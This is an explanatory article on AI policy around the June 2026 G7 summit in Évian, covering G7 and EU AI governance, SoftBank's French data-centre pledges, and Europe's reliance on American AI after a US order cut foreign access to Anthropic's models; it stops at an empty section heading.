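# AI at the G7 summit in Évian, June 2026: Macron's call for regulation and von der Leyen's proposal for US-European cooperation

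## The G7 and its work on AI before Évian

The 2026 summit of the Group of Seven (G7) took place in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June. Three days before it opened, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the two strongest models of the American AI company Anthropic, which responded by switching both off for everyone. On the last day, the summit's host, French president Emmanuel Macron, called for international regulation of the most capable AI models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that Europe and the United States work together on the matter. By then the G7 had been producing texts on AI for eight years, none of them legally binding.

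### How the G7 works

The members of the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part in the meetings but never holds the presidency. Six of the countries first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, near Paris, to discuss the oil crisis and the recession that followed. Canada joined a year later.

According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. Instead, the country that holds the presidency sets the year's priorities, hosts the leaders and ministers, and decides which outsiders to invite. The presidency changes hands every January. Canada had it in 2025, France took it for 2026, and the United States follows in 2027. France made reducing global economic imbalances its main aim and gave digital technology one of seven ministerial tracks. The whole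 programme has almost 60 working groups.

Officials settle most of the wording before the leaders arrive. Each leader has a personal envoy, or sherpa, who prepares the summit's declarations. In France, the president's diplomatic adviser traditionally does this job. The sherpas for Évian first met at Versailles on 20–23 January 2026, according to the G7 Research Group's *Analysis on the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026). Ministers and working groups negotiate the more technical texts. A short paper on what "open" AI means took three months, according to the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its staff helped write the draft, then joined the negotiations, first online and later in Paris.

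The G7 works by consensus, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7*, so a single member can block a sentence or a whole text. At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders agreed on a statement on AI but none on Ukraine. An unnamed Canadian official, quoted in The Star's *G7 summit wraps with statements on AI, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025), blamed the Americans, who "wanted to water it down". In both 2025 and 2026, the leaders issued statements on separate subjects instead of a joint final communiqué, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* attributes to deepening policy divisions.

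The declarations that G7 leaders sign are political promises. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)* describes the group's communiqués as non-binding and says the group has neither a treaty nor a constitution. No parliament ratifies a G7 declaration and no court enforces it, though a government that breaks its word may damage its reputation.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades how far members keep their commitments. Its *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) gives an average of 92% for AI since 2018, against 78% for all subjects. The AI figure deserves little weight because it rests on four commitments out of more than a hundred, and at least two of the four were very easy to keep. In 2019 the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and in 2023 they told their ministers to set up a process for discussions. Both commitments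 scored 100%. A more substantial 2025 commitment, on AI for small firms, had an interim score of 75% in the summit volume *G7 France*, though final scores are usually higher.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability available at the time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 was far behind it by 2026. The G7's main text on such models dates from Japan's presidency in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) a subject for heads of government. At their Hiroshima summit, the leaders gave their ministers until the end of the year to set up what became the Hiroshima AI Process.

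Its best-known product is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published on 30 October 2023. The voluntary code lists eleven actions for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but sets no numerical threshold for which systems qualify. The first and longest action is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. This includes internal and independent external testing at several points, "in particular before deployment". The risks to test for include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should also watch for misuse after release, publish reports on what each major new system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect their model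 weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The remaining actions cover matters such as labelling AI-generated content, technical standards, and personal data and copyright.

So testing models for dangerous abilities before release was already an agreed G7 norm nearly three years before Évian. The G7 presented the code as a stopgap for companies to follow while governments worked out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and it let each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way.

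The code included no way to show whether anyone followed it, so in 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, to develop a reporting framework. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The framework opened in February 2025.

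To report, a company answers every question on how it handles the eleven actions, attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and repeats this at least once a year. The OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that no question is blank and that the links open, but they do not check the substance of the answers. Under the OECD's own rules, a listing is neither a certification nor an endorsement, although the French Foreign Ministry describes the scheme as certifying companies that apply the code successfully. The OECD may remove a company whose conduct turns out not to match its report, but because OECD staff do not verify the reports, evidence of a mismatch would normally have to come from elsewhere.

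Twenty organisations had reported by April 2025, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* reviewed their reports and found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. It found the reports sometimes hard to compare, because the scheme's broad definition of advanced AI covered both frontier developers and small teams working on regional language models. Participants strongly opposed any ranking, arguing that it would penalise candour. By 4 May 2026 only 25 organisations had published reports, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group.

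On 28 May 2026, the day before the G7's digital ministers met in Paris, the OECD (2026) launched a second version with separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications on them or only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to report. The scheme had moved far enough from its first purpose that the list included the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic and Google, which had both reported in the first round, were not on the launch list.

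### The Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada began a second strand of G7 work when Macron and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, announced an international panel on AI before the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec. The idea became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which started in 2020 with fifteen members, including the United States and India. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work and kept its name.

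The partnership now has 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. China is not a member. Members must adhere to the OECD's 2019 principles on AI and pay €20,000 a year, and existing members admit new ones by consensus. A ministerial council gives direction, a plenary meets twice a year, and more than 500 experts do research through centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo. The partnership produces advice and common vocabulary, but it has no power over companies or governments and does not license or inspect models.

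### Paris and Kananaskis, 2025

Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It followed summits on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, and ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and Planet. By Kirton's count, 62 countries accepted the statement, as did the EU and the African Union, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

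Four months later both countries joined a G7 statement on AI without difficulty. Canada, which held the presidency, had chosen different topics for it. The leaders' statement at Kananaskis, "AI for Prosperity", dealt with the use of AI by small firms and public services and with the electricity needed to run it. Kirton counted 47 commitments in it, of which eight recognised any risk. At the 2018 Charlevoix summit, which Donald Trump also attended, 21 out of 24 had dealt with risks. The leaders launched a roadmap for AI adoption by small businesses and a competition for AI in government, and ordered a work plan on AI and energy, which ministers delivered that autumn. The G7 also changed its description of the AI it wanted, from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in 2023 to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" in 2025.

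### The ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026

France's presidency had to build on this. The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, seventeen days before the summit, with the EU, the OECD and five invited countries: Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland. Their text was also the preparatory document for the leaders.

France got less from the meeting than it wanted. Two days beforehand, its officials told reporters that the United States would not commit to tackling the environmental impact of the technology and was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*).

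The G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) discusses risk under the heading "Promoting Secure AI". The ministers recognised that AI systems "may introduce and be subject to certain risks", such as design flaws and security vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors may misuse them for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They promised to address these risks with a "pro-innovation approach" and to make sure that governments understand advanced AI. They praised the new version of the Hiroshima reporting framework and promised to start discussions on making risk assessment methods easier to compare, with the OECD and members of an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Experts would also continue to exchange techniques for detecting AI-generated content.

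The ministers' text covers less on frontier models than the 2023 code. The ministers did not ask developers to test models before release, and they left out self-copying models, which were on the earlier list of risks. They also did not address who should have access to a powerful model, or what happens when one government withdraws that access. The US order raised the second question two weeks later.

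The ministers treated openness more carefully in a separate non-binding annex, the G7's *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026). Companies often call a model "open" when they have released its weights and little else, sometimes under a licence that forbids certain uses. The ministers proposed four labels, from most to least open.

| Label | What the developer releases free of charge | Licence |
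|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, the code to run the model, the code to train it, all training data | Open source |
| Open Source AI | The same, but with a detailed description in place of any data that the developer legally or technically cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run the model | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run the model | Restricted, for example by country or type of use |

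The scale does not cover models that a company keeps on its own servers, as Anthropic does with Claude. The ministers said open models offer good value for money, easier adaptation to local needs and "strategic digital autonomy", which appeals to countries that buy most of their AI from abroad. They acknowledged concerns about malicious use and security but left those risks for later study.

The G7 members continued the Canadian programme on AI adoption without disagreement. They prepared a tool with the OECD for small firms to assess their readiness for AI, and backed guidelines for governments that buy AI systems.

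In the final text, the ministers recognised that digital technologies "consume an increasing amount of natural resources and energy" and that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids "at current energy production levels". As remedies, they named a larger and more reliable energy supply, modern grids, more efficient models and hardware, and the voluntary sharing of good practice. The text does not contain the words "climate" or "emissions" and sets no target for data centres. The ministers only "note" France's survey of sustainable practices, whereas on other subjects they "welcome" or "commend".

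Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, presented this as progress. In CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*, she said France had sought and obtained American recognition that the issue "needs to be discussed", which the United States had not granted when talks began. In Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, she called it a huge step but conceded that France would have liked to go further. Her view was fair given the initial American position, but Washington accepted only that the issue needed discussion and took on no obligation to act on it.

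The ministers agreed most firmly on protecting minors online, which had little to do with frontier AI. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, summarises the seven principles they supported. These include age checks, protection built into services from the design stage, and action against AI-generated sexual images of children. The principles address the conduct of companies, though again without binding them.

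### The EU AI Act

The EU, a participant in these talks, already had binding rules of its own. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the serious risks they pose, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Providers of all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, must keep technical documentation, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The Act does not require providers to get official approval before releasing a model.

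These duties had applied since 2 August 2025, as the law firm CMS notes, so they were already binding on frontier developers when the leaders met in Évian in June 2026, but the Commission could not yet fine developers for breaching them. The AI Office's full powers to investigate and penalise began only on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation.

The EU changed the Act's timetable that summer with an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to make the output detectable as artificial, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the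 Slovenian regulator AKOS. The duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models, stayed on schedule, as the lawyer Sarah Pearce points out.

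## France's investment pitch: SoftBank's data centres and Choose France

While the EU was regulating AI models, France was trying to attract the data centres that run them. Macron courted investors at the Paris summit of February 2025 and again at Versailles on 1 June 2026, two weeks before Évian. He could offer them plenty of nuclear electricity, as well as help with sites and permits. The chips and most of the money had to come from abroad, and French politicians disagreed over whether such projects would make the country more independent.

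### The pledges of February 2025

Investors promised €109 billion for France around the time of the AI Action Summit, according to Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank. How much they have spent since is unclear, but the record of one large project suggests that little of what they promised was running when the G7 met.

The project is a campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Its backers are MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, the American chipmaker Nvidia, the French developer Mistral AI and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. They presented it in May 2025, three months after the summit, and were still holding a public consultation that October and November. Marquet (2026) gives a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a cost of between €8 billion and €50 billion.

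French data centres had 714 megawatts (MW) of installed power in 2024, and the industry expects about 2.3 GW by 2030, according to France Datacenter's *Plaidoyer pour un numérique utile, responsable et ancré dans les territoires* (2026). The state environment agency ADEME counts more broadly and finds 350 data centres with 2.6 GW (Baldassin, Urvoy-Keller and Lopez Pacheco, 2026).

Announced investments are often later reported as money already invested. *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), from the business school EGE, cites a United Nations figure of $69 billion that investors had announced for French data centres in nine months. The industry body France Datacenter lists what appears to be the same $69 billion as money "invested" in 2025.

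### SoftBank's €75 billion

SoftBank Group is a Japanese technology investor run by Masayoshi Son. According to Techzine, it holds a stake in OpenAI and is one of its customers. On 30 May 2026, SoftBank announced that it would develop and operate 5 GW of AI data centres in France at a cost of up to €75 billion (SoftBank Group, 2026). According to Macron, he and Son first discussed the idea in early April, during his state visit to Japan, and he challenged Son to have it ready by 1 June. Fortune (2026) attributed the deal to personal diplomacy between the two men.

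The first phase accounts for €45 billion and 3.1 GW, which SoftBank plans to deliver by 2031 at three sites in the northern region of Hauts-de-France:

- At Bosquel, near Amiens, a joint venture with the French company Sesterce is to build 1 GW. SoftBank owns the majority. A separate statement by SoftBank Group (2026) promises 400 permanent jobs and a €10 million fund to promote the use of AI in the region.
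- At Bouchain, the state-owned electricity company EDF is providing the site of a former power plant, according to Capacity.
- At Loon-Plage, in the port area of Dunkirk, SoftBank plans a data centre. Elsewhere in the port, it will make enclosures for its data centres in one factory, and the French firm Schneider Electric will assemble power modules in another.

SoftBank has not published a split of the remaining 2.1 GW between Bouchain and Loon-Plage.

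Only the first phase is firm, and sources differ on how firm it is. In his speech beside Son, Macron (2026), in *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*, called the €45 billion confirmed and the three gigawatts certain. Nachez (2026), in *Choose France 2026*, described the sum as a contractual commitment. SoftBank's announcement refers to a "commitment" and "plans to deliver" the capacity, but mentions no contract for the whole amount and includes the usual warning that forward-looking statements may turn out wrong. The other €30 billion is an option. Macron said the state had already identified more sites, and The Connexion's *Foreign investors pledge more than €90 billion in France* reports that the expansion depends on the success of the first phase.

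Macron wants the three sites finished between late 2029 and mid-2030 and in full production by the end of 2030, while SoftBank allows itself until 2031.

SoftBank did not say how much of the €45 billion for its French data centres would be its own money, how much it would borrow and how much would come from partners or future tenants. In November 2026 it reported a quarterly loss of $7.1 billion. According to Begeek's *Le boom de l'IA piège SoftBank dans un investissement colossal* (2026), more than half of the loss came from power-generation equipment, because SoftBank had bet heavily on gas turbines to supply future AI data centres. The loss does not directly affect the French sites, which are to draw on the public grid, but it leaves SoftBank less able to finance them.

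### What the €93 billion contains

Choose France is an annual meeting at which the president tries to persuade foreign executives to invest in France. At the ninth edition, held at Versailles on 1 June 2026, the government announced 71 projects worth €93 billion. Macron said this total included the €45 billion first phase of SoftBank's €75 billion investment but not the remaining €30 billion. Adding the two totals would therefore count the first phase twice. SoftBank accounts for 48% of the €93 billion, and the other 70 projects come to €48 billion.

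*France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives a higher total for AI and data centres alone than the government gave for all sectors combined, because it includes SoftBank's full €75 billion.

The table below lists the main AI pledges from Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*. The last column divides the amount pledged by the planned capacity.

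| Investor | Amount | Planned capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan), first phase | €45bn | 3.1 GW | €14.5bn |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €30bn, up from €20bn in February 2025 | Not given | – |
| Nebius (Netherlands) | Over €8bn | 240 MW | €33bn |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) and Bpifrance, second site | About €7.5bn | Not given | – |
| Verne and Ardian (France) | Up to €5bn | 500 MW | €10bn |
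| Phoenix Group (United Arab Emirates) and DC Max | Up to €4bn | About 500 MW | €8bn |
| Salesforce (United States) | €2bn | Not given | – |

The listed investments are consistent with the €93 billion total only if the government counted Brookfield's additional €10 billion rather than its full €30 billion. AI would then account for roughly €81 billion, or almost nine-tenths of the total. Several of the sums are upper limits. Phoenix, for example, plans about 500 MW overall, but its first campus, near Lyon, is 18 MW.

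The cost per gigawatt varies by a factor of four, probably because of chips. Nebius rents out computing power and must buy its own chips, which are the most expensive part of an AI data centre. A company that rents out buildings with power and cooling can leave that purchase to its tenants. SoftBank's figure is less than half that of Nebius, so its €45 billion probably does not cover most of the chips. Someone else would have to buy them and would then control the computing power.

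The government said the 71 projects would create more than 15,600 jobs, but few of these are in data centres. According to Reuters, SoftBank expects about 8,600 jobs in construction and 900 running the sites. At the same summit, Amazon promised more than 3,000 permanent jobs from a €400 million investment in warehouses.

### What France offers

Electricity is France's main selling point. The country generates more than it uses, largely in nuclear plants, and Macron put its exports at over 90 terawatt-hours a year. Son named nuclear power as one of his reasons for choosing France, according to AFP's *Macron announces 93 bn euros in 'Choose France' investments* (2026). The carbon footprint is also low, at one eighteenth of the American level according to France Datacenter.

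The surplus is large enough for the first phase of SoftBank's project. If its 3.1 GW ran at full power all year, it would use about 27 TWh, less than a third of those exports. But that is close to the top of the range that RTE, the operator of the high-voltage grid, expected for all French data centres together in 2035, which the competition regulator gives as 19 to 28 TWh (Autorité de la concurrence, 2025). In practice, though, data centres run well below their maximum power.

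The government's second promise is speed. With RTE and local authorities, it prepares sites in advance so that investors find land near a high-capacity power line. In February 2026, ministers approved a new 400,000-volt substation and its connecting lines around Dunkirk, under an exception to the law that protects the coast. The order, published in the Bulletin officiel du ministère de la ville et du logement (2026), predates the SoftBank deal, and the new infrastructure serves the whole area. The order does not grant any of the other permits required.

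Industry asked for more in *Plug baby plug* (2026), by the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages, a working group that the government had launched. The group wanted a single fast track covering both the grid connection and the project itself, and wanted data centres to qualify as "projects of major national interest". The drawback, EGE points out, is that this status speeds up permits by giving local officials less say.

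### From announcement to working data centre

Announcing an investment does not commit anyone to build. The investor first needs a site, and the owner or local authority usually chooses between several candidates. The municipalities around Bosquel ran a call for expressions of interest before selecting SoftBank and Sesterce. At Escaudain, one of the places in Brookfield's plan, the developer Data4 unveiled its project in late 2025, after entering exclusive talks with the local authority, and confirmed it in June 2026. Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France* describes four buildings totalling 700 MW, to be built over the coming years.

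A large project also needs a grid connection. The developer first applies to RTE for a right of access, which reserves a certain amount of power for the project, and later signs a connection agreement, which commits both sides to the works. In February 2025, fewer than 15% of the projects with a right of access, counting factories as well as data centres, had signed an agreement, according to RTE (2025). RTE warned of an artificial shortage, in which projects that are late or will never be built hold grid capacity while others that are ready to build have to wait.

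The projects also go through permitting and public consultation. The regional land-use plan had to be amended to fit the Fouju project. Marquet notes that "social acceptability" has become a concern for the industry.

In the most crowded parts of the Paris region, data centre operators wait up to nine years for a grid connection, longer than they need for permits and construction, according to *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France* (Loupia, 2026). This delay is one reason for France to steer the largest projects towards Hauts-de-France, where it has prepared sites with access to high-capacity power lines.

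Even a finished data centre may use only part of the power it has reserved. RTE has connected eight to the high-voltage grid since 2016. They had contracts for 800 MW but used only 120 MW, according to Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026). A site's power use rises as its tenants install chips, and until then nobody else can have the power it has reserved. RTE and the energy regulator have responded with a "use it or lose it" rule for reserved capacity.

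SoftBank had completed the first of these steps when the G7 met. It had its three sites and the president's backing, but still had to find money, chips and tenants.

### Does a data centre in France make France sovereign?

Technological sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to obtain and run essential technology without needing another government's permission. French ministers mostly say "digital sovereignty" and mean much the same thing. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, said SoftBank's investment contributed to that goal.

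That depends on who controls each part of the operation. The land, electricity and grid are French, but the majority owner would be Japanese. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, and the US government can restrict their export. SoftBank has listed types of customer, including AI companies, cloud providers and public institutions, but has not named any tenants. If the main tenant were an American company, it would decide which models ran in Dunkirk and who could use them, and it would have to obey orders from the US government.

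The US order against Anthropic's models, which came eleven days after the Versailles summit, barred people by nationality. French users would still have lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 even if the models had been running on servers in Hauts-de-France. A data centre there would have helped only if it had held a comparable model that the US government could not switch off, and the chips to run it.

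A parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence reached a similar view in its report of 8 July 2026. Its rapporteur, the Green member of parliament Cyrielle Chatelain, concluded in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026) that the large majority of data centre projects would benefit "hyperscalers", giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Drawing on the inquiry, Kloetzli (2026) reports in *Data centers en France* that non-European companies account for more than 90% of the power that developers have reserved. In a summary for the public, *Une enquête sur nos vulnérabilités*, Chatelain argued that a location in France guarantees nothing and that one should look at who uses the storage and computing power. She called for public control over where data centres go and a moratorium on those that do not serve sovereignty.

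The inquiry also had objections on energy. By its count, the reserved power came to nearly 15 GW, or 24% of France's nuclear capacity, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. The inquiry accepted that the country has enough electricity overall, but was concerned about local congestion, where a data centre competes for the same lines with, for example, a steelworks that wants to replace coal with electricity. It also rejected the argument that clean French power is itself a reason to host data centres.

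Other critics focus on jobs. The research firm Trendeo counted €67 billion of data-centre investment in 2025 but only 2,800 jobs. *Data centers* (Montor, 2026) compares that job count with the industry's promise of 50,000 direct jobs by 2030.

The government replies that France cannot control a technology it has no capacity to run. It considers the 350 or so existing data centres too few to secure the country's digital sovereignty, according to Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data centers ?* (2026). Anne Le Hénanff, the AI minister, argues that AI cannot be stopped and has to be mastered. Macron told Son that the project would help Europe catch up in computing power. He also stressed what stays in France, such as Schneider's factory. At Évian he later promised more public money for French AI if international cooperation failed.

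This argument has some merit. Mistral needs somewhere to train and run its models, and the Fouju project, in which it is a partner, would give it a large site in France. French courts and regulators also have more power over a data centre in Dunkirk than over one in Texas. But the argument supports capacity that French or European companies can use, and the government has not shown that SoftBank's sites will provide it. The government could ask for a guaranteed share of the computing power in return for the land, the grid connection and the quick permits. Neither SoftBank nor Macron mentioned such a condition when they presented the deal.

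The critics have trouble defining a sovereign data centre. An ownership test would exclude SoftBank but allow companies like DataOne, whose capital is entirely European. A DataOne representative told the Assemblée nationale that the company builds data centres in the United States for Nebius, a European cloud company whose client there is Microsoft. Chatelain's test, based on who uses the computers, is therefore better, but tenants can change after the permits have been granted. Kloetzli, who supports the critics, concedes that the industry's supply chains are too entangled for a simple definition. Julien Nocetti of the French Institute of International Relations told her that the aim should be to control the most critical dependencies and that nationalising everything was an illusion.

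The Senate passed a bill to regulate where data centres may be built. The bill went to the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, in March 2026 as the *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'implantation des centres de données* (2026).

When the Évian summit opened on 15 June, Stanciuc (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, wrote in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that Macron's case depended largely on money and infrastructure he did not control.

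### The projects in late 2026

On 10 November, SoftBank obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW data centre in France, according to a one-line report from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026). The report does not name the site, but 1.3 GW is too large for Bosquel as SoftBank described it in May. Fast-track status shortens the wait for a connection or a permit. Under Macron's timetable, none of the three sites will be finished before late 2029.

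The government held another Choose France, a French edition, in Paris on 23 November. It presented 273 projects worth €42.5 billion, of which only 81, worth €14.9 billion, were new, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026). The largest data-centre project was a €3 billion joint venture between the French telecoms company Orange and the asset manager Morrison, with a target of 400 MW. The government presented it as a contribution to European digital sovereignty. Orange and Morrison, a New Zealand firm, had already announced it in July, as Stan reported in *Orange and Morrison plan EUR 3bn French data centre venture* (2026).

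Demand for grid connections kept growing much faster than construction. Developers had reserved 5 GW at the end of 2024, 14 GW in November 2025 and almost 21 GW in October 2026, according to figures from the Shift Project, an energy and climate think tank, in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). French companies accounted for 9% of the reserved capacity. The industry forecasts 2.3 GW for 2030, about a ninth of what developers have reserved.

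## Europe's dependence on American AI

In June 2026 Europe got most of its AI chips, cloud computing and AI models from American companies. The European Commission had published a plan to reduce this dependence nine days before the US order against Anthropic's models showed how suddenly the supply could stop. The National (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, blamed the dependence on decades of "borrowing more than building".

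### Chips, cloud, models and applications

AI depends on four layers of technology. Chips do the calculations. Cloud companies own large numbers of chips and rent out computing power over the internet. AI developers use that power to train and run models. Other companies build applications, such as coding tools or customer-service assistants, which pass users' requests to a model.

Most of the figures below come from the European Commission's policy paper *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), which sets out the plan. The last figure is from The National, which gave no source.

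| Layer | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| All digital technology | Non-EU suppliers' share of the EU's digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property | Over 80% |
| Chips | EU share of world semiconductor production | About 10% |
| Cloud | Three American companies' share of the EU market | Over 70% |
| Cloud | EU companies' share of the EU market | 15%, down from 29% in 2017 |
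| Software and cloud | Yearly EU spending on IT products and services, mostly American | €264bn |
| Models | Europeans who use American AI models | 70–80% |

The 80% figure counts Asian suppliers as well as American ones, so it overstates dependence on the United States alone.

The chip figure covers every kind of chip, including simple ones in cars and household appliances. The EU's position is weaker in AI chips, since American companies design the most advanced ones and factories in East Asia make them. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* forecasts that AI-related components will make up over 70% of the world chip market by 2030, so strength in ordinary chips will matter less.

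EU companies lost about half of their cloud market share between 2017 and 2022, and their share has held steady since. The Commission expects the EU's cloud and AI market to grow from €70 billion in 2022 to €200 billion in 2028. European providers are therefore growing too, but no faster than their American competitors.

The €264 billion comes from a 2025 study by the consultancy Asterès for Cigref, an association of large French organisations that buy IT. This figure is higher than the Commission's forecast for the whole cloud and AI market in 2028, so it must include a great deal of ordinary business software and is a poor guide to spending on AI.

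The figure for models is the weakest. Taken literally, it would mean that most of the population, including children, uses American AI. It probably refers only to people who use AI.

No comparable percentage exists for applications. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) cites a finding, from a study for the Parliament's industry committee, that American firms dominate almost all major types of software. A European application may also depend on an American model, which software sales statistics do not capture. Von der Leyen told French employers that European businesses were adopting AI at a similar pace to American ones. If she is right, Europe lags much more in making AI than in using it.

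### What Europe has of its own

Europe is strongest at the start of the supply chain. It is the leading producer of the machines that make chips, chiefly through the Dutch company ASML. The Commission also counts more than three million open-source software developers in Europe.

Europe's best-known model developer is Mistral, in Paris. The Commission presents Mistral's models as a sovereign alternative to closed systems because Mistral publishes their weights. A customer can download a copy and run it on its own computers, and nobody can then switch that copy off remotely.

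In June 2026, no European company, including Mistral, had a model to match Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Stanciuc (2026) described policymakers and executives worrying about the scarcity of credible European alternatives in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*. She added that critics elsewhere in the EU thought one French champion was a weak basis for the whole continent. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), an Associated Press story, counted Mistral among the "smaller AI labs" at Évian, along with Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn and Britain's Synthesia. The Canadian company Cohere had taken over another German developer, Aleph Alpha, earlier in the year.

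Europe lags behind the United States in AI funding as well as capability, though the capability gap is hard to express as a single number. Five American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) were expected to invest $450 billion in AI in 2026. Funds in the EU raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States and 40% in China. According to the Commission, European AI start-ups increasingly move abroad or sell to foreign buyers when they need large sums to grow.

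### How an American order reaches users in Europe

Europeans call the risk of losing access a "kill switch". The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, defined it as the power of those who control the leading models, infrastructure or components to cut off access "in order to coerce or punish us".

A closed model such as Claude runs only on computers that its developer owns or rents. A user in Lyon sends requests over the internet and receives answers, but never has a copy of the model. The developer can therefore cut off European users by refusing their requests, and an American developer would have to do so if its government lawfully ordered it, whatever it had promised its customers. Applications that rely on the model would also stop working, unless their makers had prepared a substitute. A European court might award damages later, but it could not restore access.

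An order can cut Europeans off from American AI without singling them out or even covering all of them. Anthropic shut out everyone in June because it could not check each user's nationality.

A cut-off of chips would take effect more slowly. An export ban stops new deliveries, but the chips already in European data centres keep running, which gives their owners time to adapt. Cloud services can stop as quickly as models, and a foreign government may also demand the data stored on them. In its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), written before the Anthropic order, the European Commission warns of foreign laws that require companies to hand over data and of "unilateral decisions" abroad that interrupt a service.

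Several disputes had already made the fear credible. The closest precedent was the US sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the people listed, wherever they live. In its account of the Parliament's debate on 16 June, AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, cited both the sanctions and the Anthropic order as evidence of the danger. The European Parliamentary Research Service also points to growing American pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules, which gives Washington a possible reason to use such leverage.

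Another dispute, this time with China, had disrupted the supply of chips to carmakers. It followed the Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The Commission uses the case to show how a political dispute over one company can halt production elsewhere.

The Anthropic order only partly confirmed Europe's fears, though Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) reported that it had confirmed them. The order proved that Washington could cut off European users overnight, but not that it would do so to coerce or punish them, as in Barrot's definition, because the US government cited national security and the shutdown also hit Americans. The motive makes little difference, though, to a hospital or bank that loses a tool it relies on.

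### The Commission's sovereignty package

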